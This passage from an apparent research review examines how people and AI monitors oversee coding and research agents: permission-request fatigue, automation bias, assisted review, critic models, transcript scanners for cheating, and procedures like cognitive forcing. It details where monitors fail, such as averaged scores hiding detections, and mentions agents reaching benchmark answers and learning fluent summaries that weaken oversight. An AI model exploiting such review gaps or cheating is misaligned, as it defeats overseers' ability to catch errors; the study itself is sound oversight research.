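Because both options were defensible, none of the analysts' choices was an error. The trial therefore measured deference and can't show how often analysts catch errors. They might have resisted an option that was plainly wrong. Deferring may have been reasonable, since someone who sees little difference between two options loses nothing by taking the one offered. Repeating an argument doesn't prove that a person failed to think about it, and the paper doesn't establish whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

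An analyst who has adopted the agent's choice of measure is unlikely to question it later. Colleagues who read the written reasons for the choice will usually see no sign that it came from the agent. Asking reviewers how much they relied on the agent would not reliably reveal the agent's influence.

Older research on experts suggests the same. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which a manipulated asking price influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly said they had relied on the property and their own judgement. In another study the article describes, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, and the six most skilled were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers with the aid. Greater skill clearly didn't protect these six, though they are too few to say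 much about experts in general.

### Approving an agent's actions

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, change a file or use the internet. These requests give a person control over each risky step. But as in the older experiments, the person has to make many similar decisions, nearly all of them harmless, in the middle of other work.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers, and about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using a fast tool.

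Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests. We can infer little from this figure about how well people check without knowing how many of the approved requests were harmful. If one request in a hundred is harmful, even a user who rejects only seven in a hundred must be rejecting at least six harmless ones.

An experiment by Yan, summarised in the same paper, comes closer to measuring that. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do.

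People who are careful with one kind of check aren't always careful with another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, which isn't a significant difference.

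Developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and click through more requests. Because this was a survey, it can't show what caused the gap.

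Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Permission requests often don't give users enough information to judge them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the permission request included too little information, and some reports involved both problems.

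A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in that file. A fresh, sceptical reviewer who reads every word of the request will still miss the danger, so trust and fatigue can't be the whole explanation for missed errors. Counts of user-posted reports don't show how often approval fails, because people post them when something has gone wrong.

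### Does overseeing agents wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this problem will get worse with use. They build on the irony of automation, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. They argue that current agents tire people with constant requests and more output than anyone can follow, while people lose the skills they need to judge that output.

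Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential training loop in which fluency and fatigue reinforce each other. A tired overseer approves a plan because its rationale reads well. If the developer counts the approval as a success and trains on it, the agent learns to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, which weaken oversight further. The Wen experiment supports part of this, since training on a flawed imitation of human approval did make errors harder to catch, but nobody has shown the whole loop in a deployed agent.

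They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents are changing so quickly. They answer the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem by arguing that explanations can themselves increase misplaced trust, and that no display cures the fatigue of a long session. They therefore want employers to provide breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI, and developers to add steps that make people think before they approve.

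The evidence for a decline in skill comes mostly from activities other than supervising agents. The paper cites brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model, and Shaw and Nave mention endoscopy studies in which doctors who had relied on AI became worse at diagnosis without it. These findings are reasons for concern, but none of the studies measured whether people who had supervised agents for months caught fewer errors than before.

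Some evidence also counts against a general decline in attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users let the agent act without approval more often, but also interrupted it more often. These users may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Trends in code review are also mixed.

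People may flatter themselves when they describe their own habits, and interrupting an agent more often doesn't necessarily mean catching more of its errors. But these findings fit a different account, in which people save their attention for what looks risky. That works well when the faulty step looks risky, but badly in cases like the aquarium agent's, where the faulty step was an ordinary sentence about ticket prices.

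### Telling trust from fluency

In everyday use, the effects of trust and fluency are hard to separate because agents that write well also tend to be right most of the time. A user who accepts a polished but wrong report may have responded to the prose, the agent's record, or both. Measuring d' (discrimination) and c (response criterion) doesn't fully separate these effects. Trust in an agent would mainly raise c, but polish might raise it too, and inattention lowers d' whatever the text is like.

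Fluency and trust based on experience predict different patterns of missed errors. If fluency is the cause, it should affect even the first report a reviewer reads from an agent, and reviewers should miss fewer errors in a clumsy version of the same report. Trust based on experience should grow as correct runs accumulate, and it should lead reviewers to miss nearly as many errors in a clumsy report as in a polished one.

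Several of the experiments described earlier, including those by Kim et al. and Marusich et al. and the one in *HoT*, kept the source the same and changed the explanations or highlights. The AI started with the same reputation in every group, so its reputation can't explain the differences between groups.

Fewer studies have kept the material the same and changed people's reasons for trusting it. Parasuraman and colleagues kept the gauges looking the same and varied how consistently the system worked. Khojah and colleagues varied the label on the same code, but didn't count the faults people found. Shaw and Nave varied whether the chatbot was right, and Herdağdelen and colleagues varied which option the agent favoured. Neither of these last two experiments varied the quality of the writing or the AI's record, so a large effect in either could come from both the writing and the record.

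Even a well-controlled comparison could miss a link between fluent writing and trust, because good prose may help build that trust during earlier runs. Reviewers who have read twenty clear, correct reports may relax sooner than reviewers who have read twenty correct but clumsy ones. To detect this, researchers would have to vary the writing in the early, correct runs as well as in the later run that contains the error.

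## Whether help from a second AI system restores the lost checks

A second AI system can read all of a transcript with hundreds of steps without getting tired or bored. In assisted review, the reviewer uses such a system, which could make up for the transcript's length and the reviewer's fading attention. But the help usually comes as more fluent AI writing, which the reviewer also has to judge, and the second system may make the same mistakes as the first.

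The table gives examples of such help for the aquarium run, in which the agent estimated a child price of $20 and reported a total of $80.

| Form of help | What the reviewer might see |
|---|---|
| Candidate answers | "$80", "$84" and "can't be determined", each with a short reason |
| Subtasks | "Adult price? $30", "Child price? $20", "Total?" |
| Critique | "No page the agent opened lists a child price" |
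| Arguments for both sides | One case for accepting $80 and one for rejecting it |
| Evidence only | The ticket page and the failed searches, with no opinion on the answer |
| Automatic screening | A flag on the step that contains the estimate, with a confidence score |

### Candidate answers and subtasks

The largest test used the 3,957 items on which Shi and colleagues collected judgments. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from the AI model Sonnet, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence in each, so that raters couldn't just pick the top one. In a third condition, the AI model Gemini split each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit those answers and did the remaining subtasks themselves.

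| Items | Working alone | Candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Unsafe robot plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Each figure is the share of items on which the most common answer among three raters was correct. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people became much less likely to be right on items the model got wrong.

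Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of all items. People working alone got 36.7% of those right, so they could have corrected the model on 12.7% of all items. With candidate answers, they got 20.6% of the items Sonnet got wrong right, or about 7.1% of all items. The number of useful corrections fell from roughly 500 to 280. On the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points, which added about 4.8 points to overall accuracy and nearly offset the 5.6 points lost on the other items. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would have seen a fall of less than one point and missed the loss of more than two fifths of the useful corrections.

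With Subtasks, useful corrections of Gemini fell from 13.2% of all items to about 8.0%, even though overall accuracy rose by two points. Subtasks would have looked like a success if judged by accuracy alone.

The unsafe plans were household-robot instructions that raters could approve or refuse. Raters approved about 10% of them when working alone, 19% with candidate answers, and 15% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose with either kind of help, so at least part of the change was a greater readiness to approve.

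Another dataset consists of 106 agent transcripts, and raters had to decide whether the agent in each one had behaved suspiciously. Here help raised individual raters' accuracy from 56.0% alone to 64.8% with candidate answers and 68.6% with subtasks. But Sonnet alone scored 68.9% and Gemini 71.7%, so the assisted raters did no better than the model helping them. With so few transcripts, the margins of error are about ten points either way.

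Shi and colleagues call all these comparisons observational. They recruited separately for each condition, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people rated the robot plans without assistance, giving about 175 ratings each, while the 43 people with subtasks gave about 45 each. The unassisted raters may have done better because they had more practice, or because a few of them were unusually cautious.

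The advice was also sometimes worse than the model's own answers. Neither assistant could search the web, although the models used for comparison could on two factual datasets. On one of these, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. That dataset can't account for the whole pattern, because when all eight datasets count equally, individual raters were still 12.6 points less accurate with candidate answers on items Sonnet got wrong (95% confidence interval 9.3 to 15.8), and 10.8 points less accurate with subtasks on items Gemini got wrong.

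### How the help steered people

A list of candidate answers can mislead raters even when it includes the right one. In two datasets where raters chose between two options, Shi and colleagues looked at cases in which the model listed the right answer but favoured the wrong one. Raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time in one dataset and 16% in the other, compared with about 50% from guessing. They couldn't see which candidate the model favoured, so the reasons given probably influenced them. But questions that mislead a model may also mislead people.

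In one case, a chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. Raters had to decide whether the second message was deceptive. The correct answer was "yes", and all three people working alone chose it. Sonnet wrote a reason for each answer. It stated flatly in its reason for "no" that the message was truthful, but began its reason for "yes" with "one could argue". Two of the three people who saw those reasons answered "no".

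Subtasks are supposed to make raters think through the hard parts, but on a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of them and left none for the rater in 86.5% of sessions. In another case, raters had to choose which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Every pre-filled judgment of quality favoured the wrong reply, and all three assisted raters chose it. Three people working alone chose the right reply in at most 80 seconds. The assisted raters took between one and six minutes, and spent the extra time following the model's reasoning.

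Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had found a more basic problem with subtasks. Their method scored 0% on questions about whether an AI was being deceptive, because the model based the subtasks on the topic of the conversation. For a conversation about gardening, it wrote subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI was acting suspiciously. Subtasks for the aquarium run could fail in the same way if they covered the child price but not its source. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model explain why each subtask mattered.

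Xu and colleagues also tested a list of two candidate answers on 122 questions where the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. People did no worse with the wrong suggestions than without them, although the paper describes the result as overreliance. They got few of these questions right alone, so there were few correct answers that wrong suggestions could have changed.

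### Evidence without a verdict

Help may do less harm if it leaves out the AI's opinion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine forms of help with no help. People judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and an AI fact-checker could show them its search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The main comparison used 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low, and it was right on 60.5% of them.

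People who saw only search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when it was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out, so overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

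Evidence alone did improve overall accuracy (p = .023). But with nine forms of help tested, one result that strong isn't very surprising even if none of them works. The finding is more believable because it agrees with the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which accurate sources helped people reject wrong answers but explanations didn't.

Jain and colleagues then combined people and AI, using the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and the majority vote of human raters otherwise. The fact-checker alone was 87.7% accurate. The combination reached 89.3% with unassisted raters and 91.3% with raters who saw evidence. Practice may explain part of that last gain, since the assisted ratings were collected later and earlier raters could take part again. In a third round, the combination reached 90.3% with unassisted raters.

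By that round, unassisted individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Evidence no longer helped participants on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly worse. Help that works for beginners may therefore make experienced reviewers perform worse.

Combining people and AI also depends on knowing when to ask a person. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 percentage points this way, partly because the model's confidence was not a reliable sign of its mistakes. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and rater group. Even with the best selection rule for each, combining people and AI averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. A perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet and unassisted people would have reached 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

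### Twenty minutes of research per question

Judging one sentence is quick, and better checks might take longer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 freelancers each answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

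The group with this guidance answered 73% of the questions correctly, and the group without it answered 74% correctly (p = .19). GPT-4's answers were correct 75% of the time, so participants would have scored as well by accepting every answer unread as they did after about 16 hours of research each.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, though the increase was smaller for the wrong ones. When they found no contradicting evidence, many took that as confirmation. One participant who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer". A reviewer of the aquarium run could reason the same way, because nothing in the transcript contradicts the $20.

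The guidance was mediocre. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A newer model might write better suggestions, so the experiment is stronger evidence against this version of guided research than against guided research in general.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people answered difficult questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right significantly less often, 69% of the time, and those who also read arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time.

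These results seem to conflict with a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its records and found that, on factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who didn't (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and that participants did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Differences in difficulty could also explain the pattern, because people would discuss harder questions for longer and still get more of them wrong.

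An example shows how deferring to a model can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a total of about 55. A model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the 40 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, the total is 85, more than either would get alone. But the person has accepted all 15 of the model's errors on those 60 questions. If the questions are harder and the person knows only five answers, the total falls to about 76, barely better than the model alone.

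Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any form of assisted review with accepting the model's answer without review. Few experiments on agent transcripts include that comparison.

### Critiques and debates

A critic model looks for faults in the work instead of proposing an answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained such models at OpenAI to write feedback on code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

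The critics also invented bugs. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. The people therefore mainly removed false alarms, and there is little sign that they found errors the critic had missed. The preference figure is weaker evidence than the bug counts, because people can prefer a critique for its style.

Later studies of arguments for both sides have been less encouraging. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, showing people arguments for both "accurate" and "inaccurate" didn't help when the fact-checker was right or hurt when it was wrong, so people may have ignored both arguments. In the experiment by Si and colleagues described earlier, reading both sides made people more sceptical of both right and wrong answers. Jain and colleagues conclude from previous research that debate helps only when the debaters have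 information the judge lacks. Debate could therefore help people review agent transcripts, since a debater that has read all 200 steps has information that a reviewer who has read 60 lacks. These experiments used single questions, so they didn't test this.

### Whether model reviewers miss the same errors

If people add so little, a company might let a model review the work alone. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* with 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's standard tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong after stricter tests and a further check of the labels.

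Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering. They could read the project's code and run their own tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low → high effort | Correct patches rejected, low → high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% → 45% | 6% → 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% → 49% | 6% → 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% → 51% | 6% → 11% |

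Like many human reviewers, the models leaned strongly towards acceptance. Opus's figures give a d' of about 1.1 at low effort and 1.7 at high effort, with c falling from 1.0 to 0.7. More effort improved its discrimination, but even at high effort it accepted nearly half of the wrong patches. A persuasive account of the work can't explain the lean towards acceptance, because the models never saw the messages of the agents that wrote the code.

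Some reviews found the error and passed the patch anyway, much like the participant in the Magentic-UI study who noticed that an agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it. Across all models and settings, the reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the written feedback named the defect. A person who saw only "pass" would miss the problem. Reading the comments on passed patches might recover some of these errors, but the study doesn't report how often reviewers raised similar concerns about correct patches.

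The reviewers may sometimes have been right to accept patches that were counted as wrong. In a separate analysis after the results were in, Opus 5.5 concluded that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request didn't require the behaviour that the failing test checked. Opus 5.5 was also one of the three reviewers, so its opinion isn't independent. Opus at high effort still accepted 8 of the other 23.

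A second review doesn't necessarily help. When Opus reviewed 20 patches again at high effort, it reached the same verdict on all 20. Different models also tended to catch the same errors. Of 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but 22 of those were the same patches. Rejecting any patch that either model rejected would have caught 34, compared with about 42 if their mistakes had been unrelated. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also examines how false acceptances cluster on particular types of bug.

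Shi and colleagues found similar overlap outside code. Sonnet's correctness correlated more strongly with Gemini's (0.60) than either model's did with that of unassisted people (0.41). On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall. A human reviewer can therefore be a more useful second check than a more accurate model, as long as the reviewer judges independently.

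Model reviewers can also be too generous with scientific papers. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two models review 165 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clearly rejected papers and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones. The models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group.

Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, such as an abstract that claimed a larger speed-up than the results section. Each paper still contained the evidence against its errors, so a careful reader could have found them. When asked for an ordinary review, the models detected 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to check claims against the results, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%.

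The improvement suggests that the models had missed some errors because they weren't checking for them, but 78% still went undetected. The audit doesn't include a false-alarm rate, so the instruction may also have produced more mistaken criticism. Including the papers' figures raised the scores the models gave and lowered the share of errors they found. Richer presentation could explain this, but so could the extra material the models had to process. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews still described figures they hadn't seen.

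Both were older open-weight models, and newer ones may detect more errors. The audit also didn't test human reviewers on the planted errors, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

### Screening transcripts automatically

Evaluators with thousands of transcripts face a different problem, because without AI help nobody would read most of them. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an analysis of 6,390 transcripts, many equivalent to dozens of pages. The aim was to find problems such as refusals and faulty tools, as well as typical ways agents failed.

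CAISI (2025) warns that spot checks may not be enough because they can miss rare behaviour. It built a tool to search its past transcripts for cheating. The tool gives three reviewer models the transcript, background on the task, and descriptions and examples of what to look for. Each model returns a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The tool averages the scores, and CAISI reported detections with an average of at least 5.

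The message numbers may be the most useful part for a human reviewer, who can use them to go straight to the suspicious step and read the original text. Signposts like these raised the catch rate in the earlier example of a 200-step run, but they help only if they point to the right step.

However, averaging can hide an error that only one model spots. If that model gives the run a 9 and the other two give it a 2, the average is 4.3 and the run falls below the threshold. Reporting the highest score instead would catch this error but would also produce more false alarms. Someone also has to choose the threshold, which, like a human reviewer's response bias, sets the balance between missed errors and false alarms.

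People also have to decide what counts as a problem and check whether the tool finds it. A joint paper by CAISI, UK AISI and other evaluators recommends designing and validating a scanner in repeated rounds. The choice of model needs testing too. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner that checks whether a model's final answer fits its reasoning, and its developers found that results depended considerably on which of three models did the scanning. They also instruct the scanner not to judge whether the answer is factually correct. The aquarium run would pass such a scan, because a total of $80 follows from the agent's reasoning.

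A scanner can find only what appears in the transcripts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) notes that a scan can reveal a flaw in a test by identifying an agent that gained access to the answers. But if the answers were exposed and no agent looked at them, the transcripts would not show the flaw, and someone would have to inspect the test itself.

Suppose a scanner checks 1,000 runs, of which 10 involve cheating. If it catches 80% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs, it will flag 8 cheating runs and about 50 honest ones. A person can then carefully read 58 transcripts instead of 1,000. But two cheating runs remain among the other 942, and a random sample of 50 from that group would have only about a 10% chance of including either one.

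## Which reviewing procedures have been tested

Teams can also change how people review, for example by having them judge a task before seeing the agent's answer, or by having two people judge it separately. Most of these procedures don't need a second AI system, but they take time or cause more false alarms.

The experiments on reviewing procedures used simulated cockpits or AI output other than long agent transcripts. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people working with a coding agent, but it varied the agent's output, not the way people reviewed it. The agent's code was correct, failed visibly, or had a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks, didn't produce evidence that could have exposed the defect, or misread the evidence they had. So a procedure that only makes people check more may not help much.

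| Procedure | What it is meant to counter | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Adopting that answer unexamined | AI advice on meals and heart sounds |
| Checklists and set questions | Accepting a plan because it looks reasonable | AI plans for writing tasks |
| Rewards and accountability | Too little checking | AI answers to film questions; simulated cockpits |
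| A second, independent reviewer | One person's mistakes | Existing records of people judging with and without AI |
| Training about automation bias | Not expecting the system to fail | Simulated cockpits |
| Shorter sessions | Fatigue | Watching a dial; only proposed for agents |
| Planted errors | Rare errors and unknown catch rates | AI ratings of teaching videos; only proposed for agents |

### Judging first

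Cognitive forcing is any procedure that makes people think before they see or accept an AI's answer. Medicine already used versions of it, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, when *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. In the study, 199 online participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each pictured meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but on a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate.

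The researchers tried three kinds of forcing. In one, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and others worked without AI.

| Measure | No AI | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
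|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's choice followed when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, plain AI advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of them. Forcing didn't raise overall accuracy, though. The averages imply that on questions the AI got right, people with forcing were right roughly 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people with plain explanations. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from people being more willing to reject the AI's suggestions.

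The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute. People found the forcing designs more complex than plain explanations, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Only people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited significantly on the complete decision, including choosing the best replacement.

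### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

A more recent experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, had a less encouraging result. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes how 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose accuracy fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

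One group formed its own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this didn't improve its performance. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, this group correctly overruled the AI 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

The task may explain part of this, because judging first protects people only if their first judgement is good. In the meal experiment, people without AI did far better on the difficult questions than people who had plain AI advice. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the researchers mismatched the audio and visual cues, which could have misled physicians before they saw any advice. If the AI then gave the same wrong answer, it would have seemed to confirm their judgement.

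About 38% of the participants were still in training, and their first judgements were probably less reliable. That would make the procedure less effective, but it wouldn't explain why the group that judged first did worse, unless that group had more trainees. The 13-point gap could also be due to chance, since an even split would put only 24 physicians in each group and Neely gives no margin of error. The result is a good reason not to rely on cognitive forcing alone, but it is weak evidence that the procedure does harm.

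Judging first may also make people hold on to a wrong answer. In the datasets that *Beyond AI advice* analysed, people whose first judgement was correct kept their answer 80% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong. When their first judgement was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they switched only 34% of the time.

Few reviewers can do a 200-step task themselves before reading an agent's transcript. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests requiring reviewers to give their own answer before seeing the agent's, but warns that adding this step without relaxing an impossible deadline may leave less time to think about the most serious cases. In the earlier example, a reviewer who reads 60 of 200 steps catches 21% of faults. If making a first judgement takes a fifth of the reviewer's time, there is time to read only 48 steps. The reviewer would then have to recognise 87.5%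 of the faults they reach, instead of 70%, to keep the same catch rate.

A shorter version might avoid this drawback. Before opening the aquarium run, a reviewer could write down that the answer needs an adult price and a child price, both from the aquarium's website. The reviewer would then know what to look for after a few seconds of work, but this version still needs testing.

### Checklists and questions about assumptions

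Software teams have long used checklists in code inspection so that reviewers consider the same kinds of fault every time. In guided reading, the reviewer is instead given a task, such as tracing one value through the code from where it enters the program to where it leaves. Both methods are meant to stop reviewers from reading passively and approving whatever looks familiar.

Specific questions are more useful to reviewers. In the aquarium run, asking "Which tool result contains each number in the final report?" would expose the problem with the child price, but a reviewer who asked only "Did the agent follow a sensible plan?" would approve the run. Guided reading could also have helped the programmers who accepted the wrong assertion about two lists, because an instruction to try a list with a duplicate would have revealed the error.

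The closest test to reviewing AI agents' work comes from *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing or illogical step, and the draft repeated it. After seeing the plan and draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

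People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most (a significant difference, p = .008). The paper concludes that asking about assumptions was the most effective way to reduce overreliance, and it didn't increase mental effort. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the "what if" questions may have made people worse rather than the assumption questions making them better. Participants still rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, which is a reason not to choose a procedure based on reviewers' preferences.

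Rejections of sound plans didn't rise detectably. A language model, GPT-4o, also wrote the questions about assumptions and added a false option to each. If a team used the same method on transcripts, its reviewers would depend on a model to identify the assumption that mattered, as they do in assisted review.

### Making people answer for mistakes

If reviewers check too little because mistakes have no consequences for them, rewards and penalties should help. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this with questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that the AI model they used nearly always got wrong, and they let participants decline to answer.

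In the third study, with 843 people, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined to answer. They saw a reminder before every question.

| Condition | Correct answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| AI available, no payment | 11% | 2% |
| AI available, payment | 16% | 8% |
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% |

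Payment recovered about five of the 17 points that people lost by having access to the AI. It didn't change accuracy without AI, so it probably helped by making people rely on the AI less. They did consult it less often when paid (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3). Because the AI was nearly always wrong, we can't tell from this study how much good advice payment would have led people to reject. In Shaw and Nave's study, the chatbot was sometimes right, and paying people for correct answers didn't remove the harm from its mistakes.

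In the cockpit study with the false fire warning, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance. This had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been told this, double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. This may be because conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check carefully, whatever their employer tells them.

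### A second pair of eyes

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, but how much this helps depends on how the team combines the two verdicts. Suppose two reviewers independently judge the same 100 runs, 20 of which are wrong. Like reviewer A, each catches 70% of wrong runs and rejects 5% of right ones.

| Rule for rejecting a run | Wrong runs caught (of 20) | Right runs rejected (of 80) | Runs needing a second review |
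|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A alone | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Either reviewer rejects it | 18.2 | 7.8 | 82 |
| Both reviewers reject it | 9.8 | 0.2 | 18 |

Under the first two-person rule, the second reviewer has to read every run the first accepted. The other rule takes much less work, but it catches fewer errors than one reviewer alone.

*Beyond AI advice* tested a procedure that resembles the cheaper rule. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree, so the AI's answer is overturned only when both people reject it. The researchers simulated this procedure using ten existing datasets, which contain over 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer and fake videos, and compared the results with those of people who saw the AI's advice.

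The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall, but when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the second agreed with them only 47% of the time, apparently because people found the same cases hard.

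This procedure therefore helps reviewers make more correct decisions, but it is a poor way to catch an agent's errors. When errors are serious, a team would do better to reject or investigate any run that either reviewer doubts. The figures in the table assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, but two people who read the same incomplete final report will often miss the same thing.

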